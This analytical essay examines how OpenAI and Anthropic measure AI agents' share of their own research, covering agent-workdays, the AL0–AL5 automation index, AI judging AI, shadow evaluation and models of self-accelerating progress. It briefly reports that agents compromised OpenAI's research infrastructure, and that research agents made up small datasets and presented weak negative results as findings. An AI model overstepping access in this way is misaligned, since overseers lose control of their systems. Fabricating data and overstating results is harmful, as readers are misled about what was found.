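OpenAI and Anthropic both record what their agents do, and each published figures based on these records in September 2026. Like the Claude Code transcripts that Anthropic compared in 2025, the records don't depend on staff estimates, but they contain no examples of the same work done without AI. The companies also rate how much of the work AI did and how well it did it, often using an AI system as the judge.

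### What an agent-workday is

On 6 September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Until June, its agents had run for less time in total than its people had worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours during which an agent is running. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday therefore means 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculated. An agent running nonstop for a week logs 21 agent-workdays, while a person works five days. OpenAI could reach a ratio of 3.1 with one agent per person running about 74% of the time, so the ratio does not mean that each researcher has gained three colleagues.

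Runtime is also a poor measure of work. An agent may spend hours waiting for a training run or repeating a mistake, or it may write in a minute what would take a person an afternoon. Ten agents that each read the same files before starting use more hours than one agent that reads them once.

The total could also come largely from a minority of heavy users. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day and the 90th percentile more than $7,000, at the API prices OpenAI charges outside developers. If a tenth of the staff used 22 agent-workdays a day each and everyone else used one, the average would be 3.1. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

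Willison thought the chart of the median researcher's spending best illustrated the growth in agent use at OpenAI. The median researcher's $600 a day is about $13,000 over a month of 22 working days, or 15 times what the customer-support software company that He and colleagues studied spent per developer on Claude Code in April. OpenAI's own cost is presumably well below API prices, and its researchers have less reason than a paying customer to economise. The figure would also double if they switched to a model that cost twice as much per token and did exactly the same work.

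Anthropic published a different measure of agent use on 17 September. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If that number held around the clock, it would amount to 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays a day. At OpenAI's ratio, that would correspond to about 29,000 people working each day, far more than Anthropic employs in research. Either Anthropic's staff use agents much more heavily or the two companies count running agents differently.

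Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions by these agents in August. That is roughly one every 80 seconds for each running agent, so many of them may have spent much of their time waiting for something to finish.

OpenAI has since repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay about why business customers will find more work worth paying for. The figure is informative about how much AI the company uses, but a customer who reads it as a measure of how much more work gets done would be misled.

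### More experiments, and very little planning

In August, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI says this coincided with greater use of Codex, but that its available compute had also grown significantly. More compute would allow more experiments even if nobody used agents.

August was also an unusual month. On 20 July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August it added limits on Astra, its most capable model. The following week, it allocated 59.2% fewer chips to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for Astra-class models. It allocated 17.2% more to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction.

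These numbers imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in this kind of training, and the total fell by only about 2%. Experiments on smaller models usually need fewer chips, so if researchers moved from Astra to smaller models, they could have run more experiments with the same compute. The restrictions may therefore explain part of the August record.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using six categories from Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output.

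The planning share is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so it probably understates how much agents affect planning. A decision to abandon an approach takes one sentence, while the code to test that approach can take thousands of lines. OpenAI's description of how its researchers work is better evidence, and in it people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

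The evidence that agents help with troubleshooting is clearer. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them so that it could improve other systems. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel run by people. Researchers would presumably have gone back to their colleagues if the agents' answers had been useless. Having fewer questions to answer also saves the experts time.

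### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them between January and July. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and found that success rates had generally risen in several groups. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

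The success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier can determine the outcome of 50, of which 40 succeeded. The published rate would be 80%, but if only 20 of the other 50 succeeded, the true rate would be 60%. The gap could be large in research, where it is often unclear for weeks whether an analysis was right.

The agents may also have improved more than the success rates suggest, because people give an agent harder problems as they come to trust it. Grouping tasks by human working time does not hold difficulty constant, since setting up a familiar test and tracking down an unexplained drop in a model's scores might each take a person six hours. But researchers may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would raise the success rate even if the model had not changed.

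A better test would give each new model the same set of past research tasks. OpenAI's records can't serve as this test because the tasks in them change every month along with the models.

### The "automated research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and that September it said it had reached this goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

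OpenAI set the goal, chose the definition and judged the result. Fortune (2026) noted that the claim rested on the company's own measurements. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed one in five multi-day tasks could arguably meet it.

The definition of the planned intern may also have become less demanding. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a summary of the journalist Will Douglas Heaven's interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the intern as able to tackle tasks of a few days "independently". By September the definition specified human direction. The summary may not use Pachocki's exact words, but the difference matters because so many successful tasks of less than a day needed a person to step in.

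The name "intern" is not unreasonable, since human interns also need direction. Up to half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed no intervention, which would have been remarkable a year or two earlier.

In July OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers multiple weeks. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card does not mention this.

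### Epoch AI's scale

The categories OpenAI used come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks they involve, which economists use to study automation. Its description of a computer research scientist is too vague for tracking AI research, because it lists tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software.

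Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks. The "run" category includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large chip clusters working, and keeping a model available to its users. Epoch AI split a task when its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. It then rated how far AI had automated each task, from 0 to 5. Anthropic uses the same scale with the labels AL0 to AL5.

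| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces together |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
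| AL5 ("autonomous") | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls these ratings "quite subjective". AL3 and AL4 are especially hard to tell apart, because the distinction depends on how closely a person directs the AI and how much work counts as most of the task. Two raters could easily disagree on how to rate an agent that writes an entire experiment after a researcher has corrected its plan twice.

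The list could also go out of date. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to do some of the tasks that people do, such as writing memos summarising key takeaways, and may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. A company could then reach a very high level of automation while its score on some tasks stayed at zero.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic used this scale for a prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index is based on a list of the tasks involved in AI research and development, and on evidence about each task from internal records, including Slack messages and other documents. Claude does much of the work of rating each task from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic then calculates the share of work at each level.

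Anthropic rated 26% of its August 2026 AI R&D work at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Roughly two thirds was at AL3, where people still direct Claude closely. At AL4, a person still supervises, corrects and approves the work, though the headline of Ghaffary's report on the result, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, could suggest that Claude chose the direction of that work.

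The chart starts in August 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Epoch AI published its scale only in June 2026, so Anthropic presumably rated the earlier months afterwards from old records. This means the same method can cover every month. But staff may now write more about what Claude does than they did in February, when Claude was doing less and fewer people were running large numbers of agents. Better records of Claude's work would raise its ratings even if the work had not changed.

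The share of work rated at or above a threshold can also jump when the underlying change is small. Suppose, for illustration, that a rater gives AL4 when Claude does at least 80% of a task. If Claude's part in a quarter of the company's work went from 75% to 82%, the share at AL4 would rise by 25 points. It would rise by the same amount if Claude's part went from 40% to 95%. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months therefore doesn't show how much Claude's part grew, and it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

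The result also depends on how tasks are weighted. If every task counts equally, a rare decision about which model to scale up counts as much as writing experiment code, which takes staff thousands of hours. Weighting by hours avoids this, but the result then depends on whether the hours are measured before or after AI reduces them. Suppose Claude leads tasks that used to take 26 of every 100 staff hours, and people now need only five hours to supervise them. Those tasks would be 26% of the work by the old hours but only 6% of the 79 hours that people now spend.

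The most obvious weakness is that Claude is rating Claude's work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The low February figure puts some limit on the error. If half of the work was at AL3 in February, for example, Claude can't have wrongly rated more than about 2% of that work as AL4. The same error rate in August would account for only a point or two of the 26%. But mistakes are probably more common when a lot of work is close to the boundary, as it may have been in August.

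Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. The check would be more convincing if the raters came from outside the company. Anthropic has suggested that other AI companies could publish similar measurements with third-party validation.

The index also can't be converted directly into uplift, because the scale does not specify how much time AI saves at each level. Suppose 26% of the work is at AL4, 66% at AL3 and 8% at AL2. If people need 20%, 50% and 80% of their former time at these levels, total human time falls to 45% of what it was, an uplift of about 2.2x. If they need 50%, 70% and 90%, the uplift is about 1.5x. Both sets of assumptions fit the descriptions of the levels.

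Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly. In a 5 November statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish also promised that the company would publish a report in the coming weeks on the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

### Claude's ratings of research sessions

In June Anthropic published two other ratings that cover harder parts of research. The first is Claude's success rate in staff sessions, as judged by Claude. On the hardest open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points, according to gentic.news's summary of the company's essay.

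An AI judge can review far more sessions than people could. It probably does well at spotting failures that appear in the transcript, such as a failed test or an error message. It will do worse when the agent reached a plausible but wrong conclusion and the researcher accepted it, because nothing in the transcript reveals the mistake. A session rated a success may also include many corrections by the researcher, as at OpenAI.

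The second rating concerns research judgement, which Anthropic considers people's main remaining advantage. The company compared the next step a researcher chose in a session with the one Claude would have taken. When the researcher's choice was weak, the best model's proposal was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When the researcher's choice was strong, the model's proposal was better only about 20% of the time.

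The 64% figure comes from cases where there was the most room for improvement, so it does not show that Claude now has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Even an average colleague would often beat somebody's worst decisions. If half of the researchers' choices had been weak, Claude's step would be better in 42% of cases. It would be better more than half the time only if over two thirds of their choices had been weak.

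Claude's suggestions can still help a researcher who reads them before she acts, because she can reject those that are worse than her own ideas. How much she gains depends on whether she can tell which ideas are better, and the test doesn't measure that. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence than either number alone if Anthropic used the same cases and the same judge for both models.

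### When the original authors judged the work

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no automatic score, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's authors review what it wrote as if it were a conference submission. Because the paper was not yet public, the agent could not look up the answer.

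They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model, further credit for chips, and access to the open web.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
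| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers. The agents understood the questions, and many of their first ideas were close to the original authors' ideas. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the negative results as real findings. With so little data, a negative result could easily mean that the test was too weak to detect an effect.

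They also managed the project badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model credit unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. They ignored limits on the paper's length.

They used less than $1,500 of the credit over six days. That is under $250 a day, less than half of what OpenAI's median researcher used. The two figures are for different models and prices, but they suggest that the problem was not a shortage of AI. An experienced researcher with the same budget would probably have spent the rest on a larger test.

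The agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback, as instructed. Over dozens of revisions, the reviewers never recommended accepting a paper, and they found many of the problems that the human authors later raised. So AI judges are not always lenient. The weakness here was in how the agents responded to the criticism, mostly by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

The results are hard to generalise because there were only two papers. An agent that produced acceptable work half the time would still fail on both papers a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the papers unambiguously poor. To check whether the software around Opus 4.8 was to blame, they repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and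 saw nearly all the same failures.

Blind peer review has produced more favorable results for AI research. In 2025, one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, and the main ACL conference on language research accepted a paper that another system, Zochi, produced with some human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues trust such results less, because developers can submit many papers and publicize the ones that get in. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

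These two rejections do not directly contradict Anthropic's 76% success rate. A staff session is usually shorter than six days, the researcher can correct Claude along the way, and the session counts as a success if she gets what she asked for, even if the result does not deserve publication. Research without those corrections is closer to AL5, and Anthropic placed none of its own work at that level.

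Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models. For now, the best outside evidence on newer models is METR's November assessment, which covered models that Anthropic has not released. According to The Indian Express, human researchers were still in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant. McCandlish summarized that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

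## Whether faster coding shows up in faster AI progress

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. Anthropic reports that by April 2026 Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster, and that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they are a poor guide to speedups in real training runs.

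AI progress as a whole has sped up far less than coding has. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, rose in 2026 at about the same rate as it had since 2024. Much of this gap is expected, because AI research needs more than coding.

### Amdahl's law and the parts that stay slow

The first section's example of an engineer's week illustrates Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

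Suppose coding takes 30% of a research team's time and becomes 10 times faster. Coding then takes 3% of the original time and everything else still takes 70%, so the project takes 73% as long and the team is 1.37 times as fast. Even instant coding would make the team only 1.43 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would have to cover about 56% of the work to double the team's pace.

The rest of the work may also take longer. If 10 of the remaining 70 points are code review, and review takes twice as long because there is more code to read, the overall speedup falls from 1.37x to 1.2x.

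Anthropic reports another bottleneck besides human review. Outside engineering, its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. If a team has fifty ideas but can run only five experiments, the other forty-five ideas add little unless the team chooses better than before.

Anthropic doesn't think the acceleration would stop if Claude lacked research judgement. It argues that most progress is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it) and that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people kept only 5% of the work and Claude did the rest instantly, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of up to 20x. But that figure includes only people's time, and Anthropic acknowledges that experiments still need compute.

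### Compute as the other input

A simple model of research treats progress as proportional to *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*), where *L* is effective research labour (the number of staff multiplied by their uplift) and *C* is compute. With compute fixed, 1% more labour gives about *a*% more progress. Kwa used the same Cobb-Douglas form to model a researcher's day, with code and other work as the inputs.

If compute stays fixed and AI makes researchers four times as productive, progress is about 1.5 times as fast (4^0.3) when *a* is 0.3 and twice as fast when *a* is 0.5.

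| *a* | Progress at 2.5x uplift | Progress at 4x uplift | Progress at 12x uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 1.5x | 2.1x | 10x |
| 0.5 | 1.6x | 2.0x | 3.5x | 4x |
| 0.7 | 1.9x | 2.6x | 5.7x | 2.7x |

The 2.5x is Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic, the 4x comes from the company's March poll, and the 12x is what employees told METR in the autumn. Kwa's guess that a 3.5x uplift would double the pace of research implies an *a* of about 0.55. METR's November figures imply that AI sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.8. At that rate, *a* would be about 0.24 if staff were 12 times as productive and about 0.42 if they were four times as productive. Overstating the uplift therefore makes compute look like a tighter bottleneck than it is.

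Agents also use some of the chips that researchers need for experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That share must have started at 1% or less. If it reached 20% of a fixed supply, the company would have 20% less compute for experiments. With *a* at one third, that would slow progress by about 14% before counting the agents' contribution.

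More labour can also save compute. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. The quick repair presumably saved compute that crashing jobs would have wasted.

### Estimates of labour's weight

Researchers often estimate *a*, the exponent on labour, from spending. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, *a* equals labour's share of that budget. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates *a* at 0.7 from labour's share of general research and development spending in US data, which is around 70%.

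Frontier AI companies spend much more of their money on chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which by the same logic gives an *a* of about 0.33. A 4x uplift would speed up progress 2.6x with the first value and 1.6x with the second. The lower value seems more relevant for AI companies, although it predates coding agents.

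Studies also measure the inputs differently. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) counts everyone in occupations relevant to AI research as labour and calculates the exponent on compute from 2017 data. The average person in such an occupation probably has far fewer chips than a researcher at OpenAI.

The Cobb-Douglas form may be wrong, because it fixes the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) acknowledges that this assumes scientists and compute can replace each other to a substantial degree. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and got two estimates, 2.58 and −0.10.

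The two answers use different definitions of compute. The first is the amount of research computing a company has. The second is the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that the company can run, which need not rise when it buys more chips, because frontier models are growing too. Wages shrank as a share of spending under both definitions. Research computing was getting much cheaper, so the first definition suggests that companies were replacing labour with compute. Near-frontier experiments were getting more expensive and companies kept paying for them, so the second suggests that labour could not replace them. The second estimate of the elasticity is negative, which makes no economic sense, but it is close enough to zero to mean that labour and experiments are perfect complements.

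If labour is initially a third of spending and compute is fixed, a 4x uplift makes progress about 1.8 times as fast when the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, 1.6 times at 1 and 1.3 times at 0.5, and adds nothing at zero. Whitfill and Wu warn that much of the variation in their data comes from companies scaling up training over time, and that they treat all labour as the same quality. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Theorists therefore have to choose a value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between research tasks and leaves a full account of compute's roles to later work.

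### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

Anthropic does not rely on a value of *a* alone. A model can cross the automated-research threshold in the company's safety policy if it can substitute for all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times their cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic checks for this acceleration by looking for a sustained doubling attributable to AI, which its August 2026 risk report describes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to SiliconANGLE.

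The acceleration test became more important during the year. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, objected that its argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and asked for evidence that would give earlier warning. The July card for Opus 5 and the September card for Mythos 5.1 assess acceleration separately from substitution.

According to the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic compares models on its own version of Epoch AI's index, which uses internal benchmark results and sets Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130. It fits a straight line to the scores of the best models before Mythos Preview and checks whether newer models' scores are rising faster than that line.

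| Model | Score on Anthropic's index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

Mythos Preview was well above the trend line in April, and Mythos 5.1 is above it by a similar margin. From this, Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace then returned to normal. If the pace had doubled from about 15 points a year to 30, the margin would have grown by roughly six points between April and September. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide, so the evidence favors a one-time jump but can't rule out a moderate acceleration.

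A bend in this line would not show what caused it. Frontier companies have been growing their staff 2–3x a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year, so their research effort could triple annually without help from AI. Anthropic has to use internal measures to separate AI's contribution from this growth, and the card includes no calculation for doing so. Many of the indicators are sensitive, and Anthropic removed them from the public version of the August report.

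The published link between uplift and progress still comes from April's Mythos Preview card, where a 4x uplift gave a progress multiplier below 2x. In the simple model above, this means *a* is below 0.5. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before release, quoted both figures without assessing the method behind them. It expected Mythos 5.1 to help researchers more than Mythos Preview had.

By August Anthropic was less sure of its conclusion. Its most concrete research tests had saturated, and it was seeing early signs of acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI.

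Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, again citing its internal measures. The 1.8x implied by METR's November figures is also below the threshold, but METR's uncertainty range extends well above it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as an outside check

Epoch AI's index uses no internal company data. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so 2026 has brought no clear further acceleration. Progress did speed up by about 90% around April 2024, but coding agents cannot explain that because Claude Code came out ten months later.

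The figures used by Cunningham and colleagues would roughly predict a steady trend without any acceleration from AI. They estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points each time a model's effective training compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. Better algorithms add to effective compute because they achieve the same capability with fewer chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it adds about 7 points. If training compute also grows 4–5x a year, as it has since 2010, it adds another 9 or 10. The total is 16 to 18 points a year, close to what Epoch AI has measured.

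This calculation also suggests that the index is rather insensitive to AI's effect. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the index would rise by about 24 points a year instead of 17, which is only about 40% faster. After six months, the extra gain would be under four points. To double the pace of the index through algorithms alone, AI would have to more than triple the speed of algorithmic progress.

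METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before in the year from October 2025, which is harder to reconcile with a steady index. One reason for the difference is that the index follows the best model from any company, while METR examined only Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. Another is that a one-time jump early in the year would raise the average for the whole year. A jump of 13 or 14 points, followed by the old pace of 15 a year, would also give about 1.9x. Another year of data would help distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration.

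### Whether each gain makes the next one larger

Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question than Anthropic does in its test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff or chips. This requires a better model to speed up research enough that the next improvement arrives faster than the last.

In their model, this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1. The first is the growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in research effort, which they set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is the 6.5 index points from the previous calculation. The third is how much one extra index point raises research effort, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching models would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

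The researchers have almost no direct evidence on that last number, so they use Anthropic's March poll. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when evidence of any uplift was weak. A rise from 1x to 4x over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required an uplift of about 9x.

The 9% is generous. The researchers think the 4x is very likely an overestimate, and uplift raises research effort by less than it raises individual output because experiments also need chips. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a 4x uplift raises that effort about 1.6x, and the gain per point falls to about 3%. The calculation also combines the uplift from one model, Mythos Preview, with the score of another, Opus 4.8.

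Even the 12x that staff reported in the autumn would meet the threshold only if their model was less than about 18 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its lead was probably larger. But the return per point may be rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 could understate the return on the latest models. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

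This result is compatible with METR's later estimate of a doubled pace, because AI could raise the pace to 2x and hold it there without making each gain larger than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the reverse can also happen, with improvements beginning to amplify each other before any acceleration is visible.

### How a steady trend could hide AI's contribution

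AI may have kept progress from slowing. In September Anthropic wrote that internal use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If progress would have fallen to 60% of its old rate without AI but instead held steady, AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This contribution would show up in a comparison with how fast Anthropic would move today without AI, but not in a comparison with its pace before AI.

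There is some reason to expect AI progress to slow, since in many industries, from farming to semiconductors, maintaining a steady rate of improvement has taken ever more researchers. But AI companies were also adding staff and chips quickly, and outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the compute used for models since 2024, so they can't tell how much of a slowdown there was for AI to offset.

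Another possibility is that the effect is delayed, and the evidence for this is better. Code output per engineer at Anthropic more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but any research this made possible would need time to reach a finished model. Anthropic says its indicators lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration. Its published trend also leaves out some of its strongest work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release. METR's higher estimate in November would be expected if gains had reached internal models first.

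Benchmarks can also miss improvements. Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, matches or exceeds Fable 5 on agentic coding at about half the cost per task. Cutting the cost that much might take a lot of research, but an index of capability wouldn't reflect it. Scores also stop rising when models reach the top of a benchmark, though Epoch AI and Anthropic can add harder benchmarks.

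An index can also overstate progress. AI may speed up research whose results are easy to check, and benchmarks tend to reward the abilities that such research needs. Mythos 5.1 was particularly strong in METR's test of making a small model train faster on a limited budget, and METR thought Anthropic might have optimised the model's training for similar tasks. It was below expert level on tests that needed more judgement. Benchmark scores could therefore rise quickly while the harder parts of research moved no faster than before.

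### Data that would settle more of this

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could share. To tell whether AI has made up for slower growth in chips and staff, outsiders would need the training compute of each major model since 2024 and the number of researchers, counted separately from other staff. If a company's chips and staff grew more slowly while its models improved at the same rate, something else must have made up the difference. The companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. There is almost no public data on how much they spend on running models for research.

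The best way to estimate *a* would be to give randomly chosen teams more researchers, more compute or both. This would be expensive, and it would be cheaper to give them extra AI agents instead of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the researchers raised progress by 25% and doubling both raised it by 100%, *a* would be about 0.32. Managers would be guessing, much like the staff in the uplift polls, but they regularly decide whether to ask for people or chips.

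To test for delay, a company could publish each model's scores with the date it finished training, and include models it never released. To find gains that capability scores miss, it could report how much compute it needs to reach a fixed level of performance at several model sizes. Some research suggests that algorithms improve faster at the frontier than at small scale, so results from a single size could be misleading.

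None of these figures would directly show what AI contributed. To show that, a company would have to list the technical advances behind a new model and record whether each came from AI, people or both. That record would be a better guide to progress than Anthropic's finding that Claude leads 26% of its research work, because a few advances may matter much more than the rest. Without it, readers can't check METR's estimate that AI caused around 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

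## How forecasters use the companies' figures

Outsiders cannot see which advances went into Anthropic's models or who made those advances, so people who forecast AI progress have to rely on the figures that companies publish. They rarely accept those figures as stated. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Two forecasters who took the poll into account put the gain at about 2x and about 1.55x.

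### From a 90% code share to a speedup

In an October 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, as Amodei had predicted, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

If people write as much code themselves as before, a 90% AI share means ten times as much code in total. Greenblatt expected a far smaller gain because AI lets people produce very low-value code with little effort, which raises the AI share much more than it raises useful output. For example, if an engineer who used to write 100 lines now merges 1,000, and each added line is worth a tenth of an old one, her code is worth 1.9 times as much as before. If coding was half of her job, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of about 1.4x.

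A reader objected in the comments that Greenblatt was counting merged code, and that developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they submit. The reader argued that a gain below 2x would therefore mean that the quality of Anthropic's merged code had fallen sharply. The reader would have been surprised by a gain under 4x.

Review keeps out code that doesn't work, but a reviewer may not ask whether a working dashboard was worth building. An uplift of 4x is a lot to expect even if every added line is as good as an old one. If coding is half of the job, ten times as much code gives an uplift of about 3.2x. To reach 4x, coding would have to make up 60% of the job, or AI would have to speed up the rest of it too.

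Anthropic's later figures point to an answer between the two guesses. Kwa's estimate from the 8x output multiple was an uplift of about 2.5x.

Greenblatt thinks AI's share of merged lines has some predictive value and is easier to measure than the total speedup, but he says nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

### Greenblatt's estimates in 2026

In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that AI was making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive by the start of April 2026, up from 1.4 times in January. The figure is his estimate of how much faster people would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. Like METR, he thinks staff tend to estimate how long their current work would take without AI, which he would expect to give answers of 3x to 20x. He also lowers his estimate because AI-written code is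 generally sloppier and less well understood.

Although Google and Anthropic reported similar shares of AI-written code that spring, Greenblatt guessed that Google DeepMind was getting a much smaller speedup than Anthropic, because DeepMind's models were worse at coding and it probably used them less well. He said DeepMind's speedup could be larger if most of its staff were using Anthropic's models.

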